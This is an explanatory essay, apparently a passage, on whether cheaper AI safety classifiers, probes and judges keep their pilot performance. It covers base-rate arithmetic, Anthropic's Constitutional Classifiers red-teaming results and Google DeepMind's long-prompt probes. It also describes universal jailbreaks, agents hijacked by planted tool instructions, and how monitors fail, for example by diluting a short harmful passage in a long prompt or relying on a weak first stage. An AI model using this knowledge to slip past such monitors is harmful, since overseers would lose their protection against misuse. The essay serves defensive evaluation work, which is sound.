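# Do cheaper safety classifiers and evaluators keep the performance shown in well-funded pilots?

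## What is being compared, and how a loss is counted

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually add safety checks. A check may read a user's request before the model answers, read the answer as the model writes it, or grade a batch of answers afterwards to estimate how often the model does something it should not. Most of these checks are classifiers, programs that label text harmful or harmless, and many are themselves language models. Before relying on a check, a developer normally runs a pilot, a test with its own data and graders and often a budget for red-teaming, in which paid or expert attackers try to make the check fail. Routine deployment has to cover all real traffic, every day, within the product's budget. The deployed check is often cheaper than the one that did well in the pilot, or it is the same check running under conditions the pilot did not include.

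A check can serve as a filter or as a measuring instrument, which blocks nothing, and a weak check does different damage in each role. A weaker filter lets more harm through. The usual measuring instrument is a judge, which is a language model or trained classifier that grades the outputs of a safety test in place of a human. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge marks as having produced harmful output. A weaker judge makes this rate too high or too low, and people may then use the wrong number to decide on a release.

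### Where the savings come from

The simplest way to make a classifier cheaper is to use a smaller model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard from Anthropic in which the classifier that reads all the traffic is about a third the size of the second-stage classifier. A developer can also reuse activations, the internal numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads these activations, adds almost no computation. The paper estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

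In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every item and passes only some to a more expensive one. A developer can also use less computation on each check by giving the classifier less text or running it less often. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor set-ups, including one that reads only the assistant's current message and one that rereads the whole conversation at every message. A platform can also keep the same classifier but check fewer items, or employ fewer people to review what it flags.

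Some of these savings make a classifier worse at filtering harmful content but barely affect how well it measures how common that content is. Suppose a platform checks a random tenth of its traffic with a classifier that catches 95% of harmful items. It now stops only 9.5% of all harmful items, but it can estimate their frequency almost as well as before, because a random tenth has on average the same make-up as the whole and only the margin of error grows. A smaller model that makes more errors is worse at both filtering and measuring.

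### Error rates when harm is rare

A classifier typically gives each item a score and flags the item when the score reaches a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items it doesn't flag, so 95% recall means a 5% miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of *harmless* items it flags, and the base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, so a recall figure is of little use without the false positive rate.

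Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A validated classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate misses 5 of the 100 and raises about 10,000 false flags. A cheaper classifier with 80% recall and the same false positive rate misses 20, four times as many. But the daily total of flags falls only from about 10,095 to about 10,080, so anyone watching that total would conclude that nothing had changed.

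The operator could lower the cheaper classifier's threshold until it catches 95 again. How much this raises the false positive rate depends on how far the scores of harmful and harmless items overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a textbook assumption, the rate has to rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

| Classifier and threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Missed per day | False flags per day | Correct flags |
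|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Cheaper, same false positive rate | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 10,000 | 1 in 126 |
| Cheaper, lower threshold | 95% | 1.1% | 5 | 111,000 | 1 in 1,170 |

Recovering 15 harmful exchanges adds about 100,000 false flags, or about 6,700 for each exchange recovered. If a person spends two minutes on every flag, the number of full-time reviewers needed rises from roughly 40 to more than 460. If the classifier blocks automatically, it blocks users who did nothing wrong about 100,000 more times. Real scores do not follow bell curves so neatly, so the true number of extra false flags could be lower or much higher.

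The last column of the table is precision, the share of flags that are correct:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

When the base rate is tiny, the false positive rate largely determines what share of alarms are real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He imagined a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them.

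Test sets seldom resemble such traffic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents. These agents are AI systems that use tools such as email and that an attacker has redirected, for instance by planting instructions in what a tool returns. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector, which Abbasi and colleagues trained themselves, had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless session about 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of sessions, 7.6% of its alerts were correct. This share, called precision, was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary ones and 3.9% when they were the benchmark's "hard negatives".

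For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a capped false positive rate and avoid F1, a combined score that shifts with the proportion of harmful items in the test. Their cap is 10%, which would mean a million false flags a day at the invented service. No large platform would choose that operating point, even though the metric is sound. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends stating precision over a range of plausible base rates, since operators rarely know their own. It also points out that checking only at high-value moments, such as a large bank transfer, raises the effective base rate. Checking fewer items can therefore improve precision, if the items are not chosen at random.

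False positives can also lead to misses. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Staff under that load write exclusions, which tell a detection rule to ignore something, such as a backup program. Of the exclusions in the study's collection that named a file or its location, 64.1% relied on something an attacker could imitate with no effort, such as a bare filename. A false positive rate that looked tolerable in a pilot may therefore soon raise the miss rate.

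### When the check supplies the number

For a judge, the same error rates determine how far the reported figure lies from the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the relation for judges that mark answers correct or incorrect. Put in terms of harm, it reads:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

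Their worked example is a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate. If 20% of outputs are truly harmful, this judge flags 42% as harmful. If 90% are, it flags 84%. The judge overstates the share of harmful outputs when the true share is below 75% and understates it above that point, where missed harmful outputs and false positives cancel out. A developer who switches to a cheaper judge can therefore see the measured attack success rate rise or fall even though the model under test hasn't changed.

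If recall and the false positive rate are known, the equation can run backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978). Its inputs come from a calibration set, a sample labelled by both humans and the judge. A cheap judge that makes more mistakes shrinks the denominator, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, and this magnifies any error in the reported rate. With 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, the denominator is 0.6, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected one. If recall falls to 50%, the same error becomes five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability, and adds that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. The correction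 still works if harm becomes rarer or more common, but not if a new model's harmful answers are harder for the judge to recognise.

The correction fails completely when the judge misses too many failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge for customer-transaction agents recognised roughly a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper argues that when such a judge reports no failures, the reader cannot put any limit on the true failure rate without independent human labels.

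### The arithmetic of a cascade

In the simplest cascade, stage two makes the final decision on whatever stage one forwards, and everything else passes. Two formulas describe it:

cost per item = cost of stage one + share forwarded × cost of stage two

recall = recall of stage one × recall of stage two on the harmful items it receives

In an early version of the Anthropic system, stage one cost about a third as much per item as stage two and forwarded about 10% of traffic. If stage two's cost per item is 1, the cost formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running stage two on everything. Stage one accounts for 77% of that total, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues report. Making stage two cheaper would therefore have saved little, and further savings had to come from stage one, which reads all the traffic.

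Multiplying the recall of each stage gives the cascade's recall only if the stages' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each of two stages, tested alone, catches 90 of 100 harmful items. Multiplying gives 81, but the cascade catches 90 if both stages miss the same ten items and 80 if they miss different ones. It can never catch more than stage one forwards. Cunningham and colleagues set stage one's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. This is sensible, but it means the ceiling on the system's recall was known for the attacks in those datasets and assumed for others.

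Other cascades use two thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe classifies the items with clearly high or low scores and sends those in between to a prompted language model. Recall is then the share of harmful items that the probe flags itself, plus the share it forwards multiplied by the language model's recall on those items.

*CT0* (2026), on a cybersecurity model, measures a cascade whose fast stage forwards only an uncertain middle band of requests to a slow stage. On 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests, the fast stage alone caught 264 harmful ones with 13 false flags, and the slow stage alone caught 289 with 30. The cascade caught 279 with 32 false flags and ran the slow stage on 129 of the 510 requests. It therefore recovered 15 of the slow stage's 25 extra catches with a quarter of the calls, but raised two more false flags than the slow stage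 alone. More than half of the test requests were harmful, so the share forwarded would be different in traffic with hardly any harm.

### Four cells and the interaction

Replacing a validated check with a cheaper one and moving from a pilot to everyday traffic are separate changes, though they often happen together. Separating their effects takes four measurements, one for each check in each setting. The numbers below are invented examples of misses per 100 harmful items.

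| | Pilot conditions | Routine conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Validated check | 5 | 10 |
| Cheaper check | 20 | 45 |

The loss from substitution is the extra misses that the cheaper check causes under the pilot's own conditions: 20 − 5 = 15. The loss from transfer is the extra misses that the validated check suffers from the move: 10 − 5 = 5. Added to the original 5, these predict 25 misses for the cheaper check in routine use, but the table has 45. The missing 20 are the interaction, the further amount by which the cheaper check suffers from the move:

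interaction = (45 − 20) − (10 − 5) = 20

The total change, from 5 misses to 45, is 15 + 5 + 20. A developer who tests both checks in the pilot learns the left-hand column and nothing else. Those two numbers fix the loss from substitution exactly, and they are compatible with any value at all in the bottom right cell. Running the validated check on real traffic would add the loss from transfer and still leave the interaction open, because the interaction contains the one measurement nobody has made. (Its size also depends on the scale. A move that doubled both miss rates, from 5 to 10 and from 20 to 40, would show no interaction in ratios and one of 15 in items let through. Counting items is the natural choice for a filter.)

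Such interactions do occur. Abbasi and colleagues compared a neural network that reads the sequence of an agent's tool calls with a simpler model, a logistic regression. When the detectors knew every tool from training, the network led by 0.936 to 0.879 in AUROC. With every tool name hidden, it trailed by 0.674 to 0.787. Hiding the names lowered the network's score by 0.17 more than the simpler model's, and anyone testing only on familiar tools would have picked the wrong detector for a setting where all the tools were new. The network did worse because it represented unknown tools with a placeholder that training had never updated. When the researchers hid some tool names during training, the network held up at 0.794.

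In the same experiment, with the threshold fixed in advance, hiding the tool names raised the network's false positive rate from 4.5% to 73.7%. Reporting transfer loss only in misses can hide an increase like this, so each cell should include both error rates.

A cheaper check does not necessarily lose more performance on new inputs than an expensive one. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models, which are separate language models that classify another model's inputs or outputs. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on public benchmarks to 33.8% on newly written prompts, while IBM's smaller Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The new set had just 145 prompts, 135 of them harmful, and the models are rival products rather than expensive and cheap versions of one check.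 Still, the difference between a 57-point drop and a 6.5-point drop is far too large for the small sample to explain, and it means that no standard discount can turn a pilot result into a forecast.

### Why pilots shrink

Economists have found the same problem in social programmes. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind's *What Can We Learn From Experiments?* gives three reasons why effects shrink when a government expands a successful trial. First, the trial may have been chosen partly because of luck. If many teams test many programmes and policymakers adopt the one with the best result, that result probably overstates the effect. Second, the participants and setting may be unusual, with volunteers who expect to benefit and researchers who follow the protocol carefully. Third, inputs get worse or more expensive with scale. Their *The Science of Using Science* (2019) gives the example of California,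 which cut class sizes across the state after a promising trial in Tennessee, had to hire many inexperienced and uncertified teachers, and got much smaller gains. Users can also reduce the effect. *Will It Scale?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a smart thermostat whose promised savings vanished because most customers undid its energy-saving settings. For safety checks, worse inputs correspond to the loss from substitution, and unusual participants and settings to the loss from transfer. Lucky selection distorts the baseline, since a developer who tests ten classifiers on one red-teaming set and keeps the best has probably underestimated its miss rate.

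Their remedy is to measure again at full scale, which is harder for a safety check than for a school. A developer can run a shadow deployment, in which the check runs on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. This gives the flag rate, and reviewers can judge which flags are correct, but the misses are in the traffic that the check let pass. At the invented service, where the cheaper classifier misses 20 exchanges out of 10 million, a reviewer drawing unflagged exchanges at random would read about 500,000 for each miss found.

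## Anthropic's classifiers: from a quarter of the model's compute to about one per cent

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a safeguard that added 23.7% to the compute used by the model it protected. A year later the company described a successor that adds about 1%, and reported that attackers had found fewer ways through it than through any earlier version. This is the strongest published case that a safeguard using much less compute can match, and perhaps exceed, the performance of one using more. The safeguard is meant to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its designers worry most about universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that defeat the safeguards on nearly every question in such a field, because a novice would need many correct answers to make progress.

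### Two versions in the 2025 paper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the first safeguard, two language models trained as classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores Claude's reply token by token as Claude writes it and can stop it midway. Other language models write the training examples from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

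The paper covers two versions of this safeguard, and neither had both human testing and low overhead. For the red-teaming, the team built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding, and set the thresholds so strictly that the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Some 183 active participants attacked it for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), for rewards of up to $15,000. None submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

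The version that adds 23.7% to the model's compute uses Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and refuses far less. Its tests were automated. The classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%.

To compare the two methods, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the red-teaming prompts against classifiers built by the cheaper method but covering the first version's wider range of topics. The original classifiers had let 0.5% of these attacks succeed, and the cheaper ones let through fewer. But the replay favours the cheaper classifiers, because the participants had spent two months looking for weaknesses only in the first version. Sharma and colleagues caution that the comparison may not be representative.

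In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a later version in a week-long demo. The demo apparently ran the cheaper classifiers, since its questions were only about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, the 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, and one entrant found a universal jailbreak. Nobody had found one in roughly 4,700 hours of attacking the expensive version. This is weak evidence that the cheaper version is less robust, because a difference of one jailbreak could easily be due to chance, and the demo's automatic grader gave attackers quicker feedback than they would get in real life.

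The evidence on classifier size is firmer. Sharma and colleagues trained the same classifier at five model sizes on the same data, and robustness rose consistently with size. Shrinking the classifier alone would therefore have reduced protection somewhat, so any further cut in compute had to come from other changes.

### Reusing the guarded model's activations

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how far the guarded model's own activations could replace a dedicated classifier. They compared probes, and a copy of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained, against separate classifiers that used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model. All the detectors read only the prompt and were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons.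 The harmful test items were 2,500 prompts from the earlier red-teaming and about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions.

The metric suits a product that must raise very few false alarms. Ordinary AUROC averages recall over false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the region below 1% makes up only a hundredth of the score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the area between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, where the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as that from 1% to 10%. Their harmless test items included many that merely looked dangerous, so a given threshold would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on the test set.

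The single retrained layer slightly outperformed the separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the guarded model. The better probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. One of them computes a score at each token, keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, and takes the highest value the average reaches. A cruder probe, which averages the activations over the whole prompt, did worse than even the 0.6% classifier, because averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage. The researchers put the running-average probe's compute at 0.1% of the guarded model's and the retrained layer's at 4.25%, but these figures are illustrative because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model.

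Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear gain. On new examples resembling the training data, the single-layer detector did much worse than fully trained classifiers that it matched on the test. The authors think the detector's larger underlying model helps it handle unfamiliar inputs. If they are right, a developer who used such examples to choose between low-compute detectors could pick the wrong one.

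They also tried the low-compute detectors as the first stage of a cascade, with a classifier the size of the guarded model as the second. This cut compute more than tenfold without a significant drop in performance. At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged.

All of this comes with a warning from the authors. Nobody had attacked these detectors directly. The red-teamers whose prompts ended up in the test set were working against other classifiers on other models, without knowing that probes existed. A probe might hold up worse than a separate classifier under direct attack, in part because it sits inside the model the attacker is manipulating. And in a cascade, an attacker who can fool the weak first stage never meets the strong second one. (The comparison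 may also be unfair in the other direction: the small separate classifiers would probably have improved with more training data.)

### How the 2026 system works

Cunningham and colleagues developed the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper, in four steps. Red-teamers attacked the results of three of them, as well as the older design. Further testing had found weaknesses that came from judging a reply without seeing its prompt. The first step therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt and updates its verdict as the reply grows. The researchers could use the existing prompt classifier for this without special retraining. But a Haiku-sized model now had to read every reply, where a smaller one had done so before, and the safeguard's compute use rose by half.

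The second step was the two-stage cascade from the earlier example, whose small first stage forwards roughly 10% of traffic to the second. Together with other changes, this made the safeguard use 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Moving to a newer model with a more efficient pipeline alone cut the second-stage classifier's compute by a factor of three, which leaves roughly a factor of two for the cascade.

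In the third step, the team trained a linear probe on the activations of all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers. The probe's score for each token is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. Training it is difficult because each exchange has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text, but the probe has to decide at every token whether to flag the exchange. If a reply starts harmlessly and turns dangerous in its last paragraph, ordinary training penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless.

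Two changes to the training deal with this. First, the probe's scores are averages over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single odd token cannot trigger an alarm. (In use, a running average replaces the window, because it needs only one stored number.) Second, the training loss gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

weight of a position = exp(its smoothed score) ÷ sum of exp(smoothed score) over all positions

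In an invented exchange with three positions scoring −4, 0 and 4, the weights are about 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%. The innocent opening of a harmful exchange therefore gets almost no weight, so the probe can keep scoring it as innocent. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly the whole penalty on the worst false alarm, the one that would have cut off a user's answer. Probes trained with both changes let through the fewest attacks, and those trained with neither let through the most.

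The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. When every detector was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The test cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, so it did not measure performance on very long prompts, which are known to be difficult for probes.

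The fourth step combines the probe with the Haiku classifier. Averaging their scores let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, whereas averaging two language-model classifiers brought only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to the probe and the Haiku classifier ranking the attack exchanges less similarly than the two language-model classifiers did, so one was more likely to catch what the other missed. The researchers chose the weights for this average on the test data, which usually makes a result look too good, but equal weights did nearly as well, so the choice probably inflated the result only slightly.

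In the finished system the probe reads everything. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, and the final decision uses both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, the logarithms of the odds that an exchange is harmful. If the probe gives +2 (a probability of 88%) and the second-stage classifier gives −1 (27%), the final score is 0.65 (about 66%). The classifier can therefore outweigh a high score from the probe only if its own score is low enough.

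In a month of real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check and the system refused 0.05%, so the second check cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. The paper compares the four systems as follows, with the older design's compute use set at 100.

| System | Model guarded | Relative compute | High-risk finds | Attempts | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
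|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The newer model and pipeline account for a threefold saving, and the cascade and the probe account for the remaining factor of roughly 14. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the paper, puts the overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". This isn't directly comparable with the 23.7% from 2025, which was a share of the compute used to run a Sonnet model. Opus models are larger and take more compute to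 run, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to them. The relative figures in the table avoid this problem.

### What 21 finds can show

A "high-risk find" is an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. There were 21 across all four systems. The rate falls at each step down the table, but the last rate is based on a single find, so the table is only weak evidence that each reduction in compute also made the safeguard stronger.

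If finds turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing one or none is

P(0 or 1) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

where λ is the number expected. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts should produce 1.75 finds, and the formula gives a 48% chance of one or none. So a system exactly as good as the exchange classifier would have matched or beaten the final system's result about half the time. At the oldest system's rate, the expected number is 3.7 and the chance is 12%. Even a return to the oldest system's level of protection, with about twice the exchange classifier's rate of finds, is therefore hard to rule out.

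The calculation understates the uncertainty in two ways. It treats the earlier rates as exactly known, though the exchange classifier's comes from only two finds. It also assumes independence, though an attacker who has found one way in may well submit several variations of it. The red-teamers would have needed about 536,000 attempts, 2.7 times as many as they made, for a single find to rule out the exchange classifier's rate at the usual 5% level.

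The three systems that read prompt and reply together had a combined 8 finds in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all of them were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time, so reading the whole exchange probably helps. There is no comparable evidence that the probe made the system stronger than the cascade before it.

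Discovery times don't settle the matter either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the final system's fastest discovery took 30 hours, longer than the fastest for any of the other three systems. But it was the final system's only discovery, and the fastest of thirteen will usually be quicker than the fastest of one. Discoveries against the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, and the exchange classifier's one universal jailbreak took 100.

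The guarded model also changed between campaigns, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, and a newer model may refuse more on its own. Anthropic's researchers don't expect this to matter much, because the classifiers contributed most of the protection in the 2025 work. Before testing the two-stage cascade, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000, cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions, and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. Some of these changes should have made finds more likely and others less likely, and their net effect is unknown. The last two systems were tested under the same new rules, so they are the fairest pair for judging the probe. But that comparison is no more decisive, because at the cascade's rate the chance of one find or none is again about 48%.

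A language model also graded the answers. In the 2025 demo, Anthropic estimated that rerunning its grader with corrections would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. That error rate is small for most purposes, but when the count is one, a single misgraded submission could change it to zero or two.

The bounty figures also exclude jailbreaks found outside the programme. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote, outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The British and American government AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the system, according to the acknowledgements, which do not give their results. The bounty therefore shows only that one pool of attackers, at one level of reward, found no universal jailbreaks against the last two systems.

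Still, 1,736 hours is a serious effort by the standards of the field, and it was spent attacking the low-compute system itself, a test that the 2025 study of monitors lacked. If the probe were easy to fool, paid attackers making 198,000 attempts would very likely have found more than one way through. The 7,000 recorded exchanges are enough to measure the effect of substitution fairly precisely, and on them the probe and classifier together clearly beat the classifier alone. However, the people who wrote those exchanges were presumably attacking earlier safeguards. Together, the two tests make a large loss of protection unlikely, but a moderate loss is still possible, and the claim that the low-compute system is stronger than its predecessors remains unproven.

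### What the month of real traffic measured

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the 2025 system, and Anthropic's summary describes the difference as "an 87% drop". But the two figures measure different things. The 0.05% is the share of traffic that the new system flagged. The 0.38% comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, in which the guarded model refused 0.38 percentage points more often than the unguarded one. That is a difference of about 19 conversations, which Anthropic said at the time was not statistically significant.

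The older design's refusal rate in its first week in production, 0.073%, is a better comparison. The final system's 0.05% is about a third lower. The two intermediate systems refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These differences matter little to most users. On the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, 0.05% would be 5,000 refusals a day and 0.036% would be 3,600, and some of those would be correct.

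A low refusal rate shows only that there are few false positives. If the probe had stopped recognising dangerous requests in December's traffic, the refusal rate would have fallen and the results would have looked even better. In terms of the four measurements described earlier, Anthropic has tested the lower-compute check for misses under pilot conditions and for refusals under routine ones, but the number of misses in routine use is unknown.

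A shadow deployment also doesn't test the blocking, which can fail even when the classifier works. During the 2025 red-teaming, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had triggered. The 2026 paper lists such bugs among its lessons from deployment and recommends end-to-end testing.

### Classifiers in service

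Anthropic has since written several times about its deployed classifiers, reporting far more about false alarms than about misses. In one case, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, Anthropic found that its nuclear weapons classifier was flagging conversations that merely discussed the events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data. This is a loss from transfer caused by a change in the news while the classifier stayed the same.

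Anthropic made a more drastic trade-off with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The model's classifiers send suspect requests to a less capable model. Anthropic judged the risk from Fable 5's knowledge of biology so high that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), published that August, describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with help from outside experts and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

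The 85% fall could mean that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or that it became more lenient. Anthropic attributes the fall to better discrimination, and says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no miss rate before or after the change, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the fall, if any, came from leniency. The old setting had such a wide safety margin that the classifier could have become much more lenient without causing harm.

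The cybersecurity classifier for the same model moved the opposite way. Quartz (2026) reported that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours before launch on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a narrower way around the safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a retrained classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure is recall on a single known attack that the retraining targeted, so it does not indicate recall on unreported attacks. For the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity, and reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic's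 announcements about Fable 5 describe its classifiers only as smaller automated AI systems, so their results cannot be credited specifically to the probe cascade.

A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, based on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, that the blocking classifiers did not run on chats with the company's contractors for eleven months. Recall on that traffic was therefore zero, regardless of the red-teaming results. The lapse was unrelated to the classifier's price or size, and testing the classifier alone could not have revealed it.

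Anthropic may already be able to estimate the missing number. Its safeguards plan provides for more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards, when speed no longer matters. Anthropic could run these on a random sample of the exchanges that the low-compute system let through and count some of its misses. At the hypothetical service, a human reviewer would have to read about 500,000 unflagged exchanges to find one miss. An offline classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would cut that to about 500. Cunningham and colleagues report no such comparison for the month-long shadow deployment.

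## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini: short prompts in testing, long prompts in use

Anthropic's test of its probe left out very long prompts. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a study that included them, using Google's main family of language models, Gemini. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several software projects. On short prompts, several low-cost checks missed only slightly more attacks than a larger language model did, but on very long prompts they missed between 55% and 99% of attacks, while the larger model missed 6%. The researchers then built probes that also work on long prompts, but the one they selected still performs much worse than the larger model on some other kinds of attack.

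### From a score per token to a score per prompt

A probe reads the activations at every token, but the operator needs one score for the whole prompt, to compare with a threshold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common ways of getting from one to the other. In mean pooling, the probe gives every token a harm score and takes the plain average. In attention pooling, it also learns which tokens to count most. It gives each token a second number, its relevance, and computes a weighted average, with both sums running over all the tokens:

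prompt score = sum of (e^relevance × harm score) ÷ sum of e^relevance

The Google DeepMind team selected a design that applies this weighting only within a ten-token window. The window slides along the prompt, and the highest value at any position becomes the prompt's score.

Suppose a harmful request is 200 tokens long, and each of its tokens has a harm score of 4 and a relevance of 6. Every other token in the prompt scores 0 on both. A harmful token then gets e^6, or about 403, times the weight of a harmless one. With a threshold of 1, the three methods give the following results.

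| Length of the whole prompt | Plain average | Attention over the whole prompt | Highest window of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 2.0 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.08 | 3.57 | 4 |
| 900,000 tokens | 0.0009 | 0.33 | 4 |

The plain average fails first, because the harmful request makes up only 2% of a 10,000-token prompt. Attention weighting works on much longer prompts, but at 900,000 tokens the 899,800 harmless tokens outweigh the 200 harmful ones, even though each harmful token gets 403 times the weight of a harmless one. The highest window score stays at 4 because harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot lower it.

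A maximum has the opposite weakness, since it is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer prompt. If each harmless window independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

### What the probes saw in training and in the test

The study's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks and read only what the user sends. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation begins innocently and turns malicious over several messages. The researchers left out long prompts because training on them is very expensive. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, then used separate validation prompts to pick the best of the 100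 and set its threshold.

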